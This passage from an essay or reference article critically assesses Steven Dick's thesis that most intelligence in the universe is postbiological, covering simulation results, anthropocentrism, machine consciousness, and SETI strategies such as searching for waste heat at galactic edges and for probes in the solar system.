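De Visscher assumed that AI dominates wherever it coexists with biological civilisations, so he counted the galaxy as AI-dominated whenever a run produced more than one AI, however many biological civilisations it also produced. When he gave both the same lifetimes, biological civilisations became about 100 times as numerous as before, but the share of AI-dominated runs stayed at 48 percent because it measures only how often AI is present. Under the opposite rule, biology would dominate in more than half of those same runs, since the median number of biological civilisations was 68.

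De Visscher defended the rule by arguing that AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than its makers, perhaps travelling tens of thousands of light years at a time and then filling in the space between. This is plausible for a single galaxy if the AI lasts long enough, but his figures for the visible universe are much harder to accept. At that scale, AI dominates in more than 99 percent of runs in all three scenarios, but a single AI anywhere is enough for a run to count. He thought the right scale lay somewhere between the galaxy and the universe.

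The scenario with very long-lived AI supports Dick's thesis even without the rule, because the median number of AIs is more than 200 times the median number of biological civilisations. But De Visscher gave AIs a median lifetime 100,000 times that of biological civilisations, so this result mostly reflects the lifetimes he chose.

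## Human-centred assumptions and the problem of testing

Any estimate of how much intelligence is artificial needs a definition of intelligence. Dick set that definition aside as "beyond the scope of this article" and relied instead on two human examples, the brain of *Homo sapiens* and the electronic computer. This invites the charge of anthropocentrism, the treatment of human traits or values as the standard for all minds.

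The missing definition of intelligence matters because, according to the Intelligence Principle, cultures improve intelligence as far as they can. Dick's paper offers no way to decide whether a species' intelligence would rise or fall if it gave up some speed of thought for better judgement, or merged its members into one slow collective mind.

### Intelligence without a brain

*Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (Slijepcevic, 2020) defines intelligence much more broadly. Slijepcevic, a biologist at Brunel University London, argues that all organisms are cognitive agents and that human-type intelligence is only a fraction of the range. Sugar dissolved in water, for example, is only potential information until a bacterium detects it. The bacterium then processes this information and changes its structure or behaviour, which Slijepcevic counts as natural learning. He names Dick once,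 in a list of futurists who expect AI to surpass human intelligence, and complains that their scale includes little besides people and their machines.

If bacteria count as intelligent, most intelligent life on Earth is microbial, and a postbiological universe is much less plausible. But Dick ruled out this reading when he wrote that such a universe could still contain lower forms of life. A definition of intelligence that includes bacteria is also of little use to SETI researchers.

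Slijepcevic adds that complex organisms are far more sophisticated than machines can ever be. Even if he is right, a machine may not need that sophistication to outthink its makers, just as an aeroplane flies faster than a bird despite being much simpler. His more useful point is that intelligence takes many forms, and some may not lead to anything like a computer.

Dick's choice of the computer as the model for alien futures may also owe something to his own time. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, recounts that scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy our world. She suggests that the Cold War may have prompted the field's interest in threats to humanity. But the worry about machines is older than the computer. Dick quoted the writer Samuel Butler, who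 warned in 1863 that machines were "gaining ground upon us". Butler was thinking of the machines of the Industrial Revolution, so people seem to expect the machines of their own time to overtake them.

### Would alien machines be conscious?

Like Dick, whom she names, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be postbiological. Her essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published in 2016) points out that neurons reach a peak speed of about 200 cycles a second, while the transistors in microprocessors reach billions, and that an AI can copy itself and survive conditions that would kill an organism. But she questions an assumption many people would make, that such a mind would have any experiences at all.

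Schneider gives several reasons to doubt that postbiological minds would be conscious. Silicon might lack whatever property of neurons produces consciousness. Engineers might avoid building conscious machines, since putting them to work could amount to slavery. A superintelligence might also do without consciousness for efficiency. People need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks. An experienced driver hardly needs it on a familiar road, and a mind that had mastered everything might never need it.

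That last argument is rather human-centred, because it generalises from the division of labour in human brains to minds that may have nothing like it. It also assumes that a superintelligence would run out of new problems, although Dick expected it to go on looking for them. Schneider has taken a more hopeful view elsewhere. Her chapter *Alien minds* (2015), in a book that Dick edited, leaves open whether superintelligent aliens would be conscious, and in an abstract of *Alien Minds* she judges it likely but not certain that they would be.

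Dick's thesis doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious, because he defined strong AI by what machines can do. Consciousness matters more to his description of what postbiologicals would be like, since he thought it highly likely that they would care about spiritual principles, altruism and the arts. It is hard to say in what sense a machine without experiences would be interested in symphonies, even if it could catalogue all of them.

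### Dick's replies

Dick accused ordinary SETI of the same fault. He thought its researchers showed what the novelist Arthur C. Clarke called "a failure of imagination" when they pictured aliens as more advanced humans. He also recognised that they have to search with current technology, so they prefer to assume that aliens use something similar.

The accusation is fair, but it also applies to Dick. He dropped the assumption that aliens are flesh and blood, but still assumed that their history follows the path he expected for ours, from biology through computers to AI. By 2008 he had conceded that his idea might be too close to the world view of his own time.

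Dick (2015) later wrote in *Transcending anthropocentrism* that we cannot "get out of our heads" however hard we try. But he suggested imagining a broader range of minds, as the best science fiction does, and studying the diversity of life and intelligence on Earth. For the latter, he gave the example of the neuroscientist Lori Marino, who sees intelligence as a matter of degree that begins with the first neurons.

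This is sensible advice for SETI, but it does little to support the postbiological thesis. Research on octopuses and crows can show how differently brains solve problems, but it can't provide a second example of a culture that invented computers, let alone one that became artificial. Dick returned to anthropocentrism in *Can We Transcend Anthropocentrism?* (2018), a chapter of his *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact*. The chapter also discusses postbiological intelligence, so he evidently saw the two subjects as connected.

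Anthropocentrism alone doesn't make the thesis false. Everyone who reasons about aliens has to start from the example of Earth, including those who think aliens are biological. The objection is strongest against detailed claims about how alien machines would behave, and astronomers would need those claims to test the thesis.

### What would the machines want?

Dick made several such claims in 2003. He expected postbiologicals to roam the galaxy, since they could live wherever they found energy and materials. He thought they might use radio among themselves but would probably not want to talk to "embryonic biologicals like humans". But they would constantly try to learn about young cultures, much as anthropologists study human origins, and so "may be closer than we think".

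In the same paper, Dick wrote that the differences between their minds and ours might make communication impossible. He also admitted that, without knowing their motivations, "we are unable to predict the nature of civilizations" so much older than our own. This view is difficult to reconcile with predictions about whom they would talk to.

Dick tried to get round the difficulty by giving postbiologicals a single motive, the growth of knowledge, which he took from the Intelligence Principle. But that motive could lead to very different behaviour. A machine that wanted to learn about humans might watch them in secret to avoid disturbing them, or it might ask them questions. Dick recognised that postbiologicals might have other purposes. He mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, some of which travel the galaxy trying to improve events, and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, machines that hunt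 down life.

Other writers have imagined quite different alien machines. An article in Scientific American suggests that machines free of natural selection need not be expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". On 13 September 2026 the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb proposed a new field called SETAI, the search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence. According to Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026), he thinks an advanced AI might not share our curiosity or our desire to talk to other species. That lack of curiosity may explain the machines' silence, whereas Dick's machines are silent despite being curious about us.

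Loeb's essay also shows how readily current events shape ideas about aliens. He began with recent AI news, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and a call by its chief executive to slow down the most advanced systems. He then suggested that alien machines might communicate or compute in ways we cannot detect, perhaps using gravitational waves or dark matter. There is no evidence that such technologies are possible, and failing to detect them would not be evidence for or against the machines' existence.

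### What silence can show

Astronomers have searched for more than sixty years without confirming any sign of alien technology. *Study revisits chances of detecting alien technosignatures* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that they have explored only a tiny fraction of the search space. The lack of detections fits Dick's thesis, but it fits a galaxy with a few biological civilisations almost as well, and an empty galaxy perfectly.

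Suppose the silence so far had a 99 percent chance of happening if the thesis were true and a 90 percent chance if it were false. Someone who started with even odds should then be only 52 percent confident in the thesis. The percentages are made up, but any two of similar size would leave the odds nearly unchanged.

A signal might not settle the matter either. If machines sent it, astronomers could have overheard them talking to each other, as Dick thought possible, while biological senders could belong to the small minority he allowed for. Even if those senders were still biological 5,000 years after inventing computers, Dick could reply that they had not had enough time, as he could about late AI forecasts on Earth.

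Dick's thesis is a claim about proportions, so a large enough sample of civilisations would test it. If at least half of very old civilisations were artificial, the chance that 20 picked at random would all be biological would be less than one in a million. But astronomers have no such civilisations to examine, and a real sample would not be random. If machines seldom signal to young species, as Dick expected, radio searches would mostly find biological civilisations even in a postbiological universe.

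### A search in the cold outer galaxy

Some researchers have made the idea easier to test by adding assumptions about what machines need. The most developed attempt is Ćirković and Bradbury's *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006). They adopt Dick's Intelligence Principle by name and infer that advanced civilisations will want to process information as efficiently as possible.

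Physics then suggests where to look. Erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. Halving the temperature therefore halves the minimum cost.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum energy per bit | Share of the cost at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 1 |
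| Inside a cold interstellar cloud | 10 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules | 1/30 |
| Space far from any galaxy | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules | About 1/110 |

Cold clouds are unsuitable as permanent homes because they form stars and last only about a million years. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore look to the edge of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm a computer. In the outermost regions, temperature falls with the square root of the distance from the galactic centre. A computer four times as far out would be half as warm and could do twice as much computing with the same energy. These gains would stop at about 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

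The outer galaxy also has fewer exploding stars. Heavy elements for building are scarcer there, but Ćirković and Bradbury argue that an advanced civilisation could make its own by controlled fusion and waste much less energy than stars do. Matter of every kind becomes scarce further out, so they expect most advanced civilisations to settle in a ring near the galaxy's edge.

The journey's benefit to a civilisation is questionable. Ćirković and Bradbury estimate that efficiency rises considerably beyond about 33,000 light-years from the centre. But their figure for the energy of starlight in the Sun's part of the galaxy implies that a perfectly black object there, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 K. On this rough calculation, a civilisation could get most of the efficiency gain by moving away from its own star. Going on to the coldest possible place would cut the remaining energy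 use by only about a fifth. A working computer would also give off heat, so the temperature around it would matter less.

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions, some of them routine, such as the universal validity of physical laws. The last, which they call the most controversial, is that advanced civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biology or culture. They argue that a civilisation devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want as much computing power as possible. This argument resembles Dick's own case for knowledge and has the same weakness, since a civilisation might decide that it had enough.

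"Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI" (2006), by Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, predicted that conventional radio searches would find nothing. That has been correct so far, but Frank Tipler, who thought there was nobody to find, would have predicted the same. A better test is the paper's proposal to look for signs of huge engineering projects, such as waste heat, around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, because few other theories predict such projects there.

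If astronomers looked carefully and found none, at least one of these claims would be false: that machine civilisations exist in those galaxies, that they value efficient computing above other things, that they migrate to get it, or that they build structures large enough for us to see. The result would not show which claim was wrong. Migration would be the easiest to give up, and doing so would leave Dick's thesis unaffected. Even the case against migration might be weak, because Ćirković and Bradbury expect these civilisations to be compact and hard to detect from far away.

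Detecting a civilisation's heat wouldn't confirm Dick's thesis either. Ćirković and Bradbury write that their argument favours compact, efficient civilisations "in both biological and postbiological cases", so the heat could come from either kind. Dick also expected postbiologicals to roam the galaxy, while Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that a machine civilisation would gain anything by scattering parts of itself across the galaxy. Both views start from the Intelligence Principle, which suggests that their predictions depend mostly on other assumptions.

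### Looking closer to home

In his 2002 response to Dick, Tough moved directly from the thesis to proposals for searches. He wanted society to triple its support for SETI and urged researchers to study the leading thinkers on AI and point telescopes at places other than planets. He reasoned that very intelligent machines would send probes to study other cultures. If they had begun long ago, he argued, at least one probe had presumably reached our solar system, so people should look for it.

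Tough suggested inviting any alien probe to make contact. Eighty scientists, students and artists had set up a website for this purpose, in case a probe was monitoring human communications. But he also thought that aliens would be unlikely to respond if they saw that humanity was unprepared, so the lack of an answer is weak evidence that no probe is there. Finding a probe wouldn't show that its makers had become artificial, since humans have sent probes out of the solar system while remaining biological.

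*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) gives more detailed reasons for a search of this kind. Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, considers civilisations whose AI can run and extend industry away from their home planet. He argues that small interstellar probes would be so cheap for them, and so useful as backups, that it is hard to believe every such civilisation would refuse to send any. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light would carry about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in roughly ten million years. If an old civilisation had spread this far, Ivliev would expect to find small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits.

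He acknowledges that such quiet expansion may be difficult to distinguish from no expansion. Probes might be very sparse or too small for current instruments to detect, or civilisations might all have ethical reasons for not sending them. He prefers the simpler explanation that no civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us. Careful searches of the places where probes could survive would test this more directly, because each search that found nothing would make his explanation more likely.

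Even then, an empty solar system wouldn't suggest that civilisations elsewhere were biological, which is what would count against Dick's conditional claim.

These proposals can still be worth following, because searching the Moon for artefacts or the edges of galaxies for waste heat could reveal things that a radio telescope aimed at Sun-like stars would miss. Dick's thesis has encouraged people to think about such places, but searching them does not require accepting it. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for the infrared glow of giant alien structures, a method that works equally well whether the builders are machines or animals.
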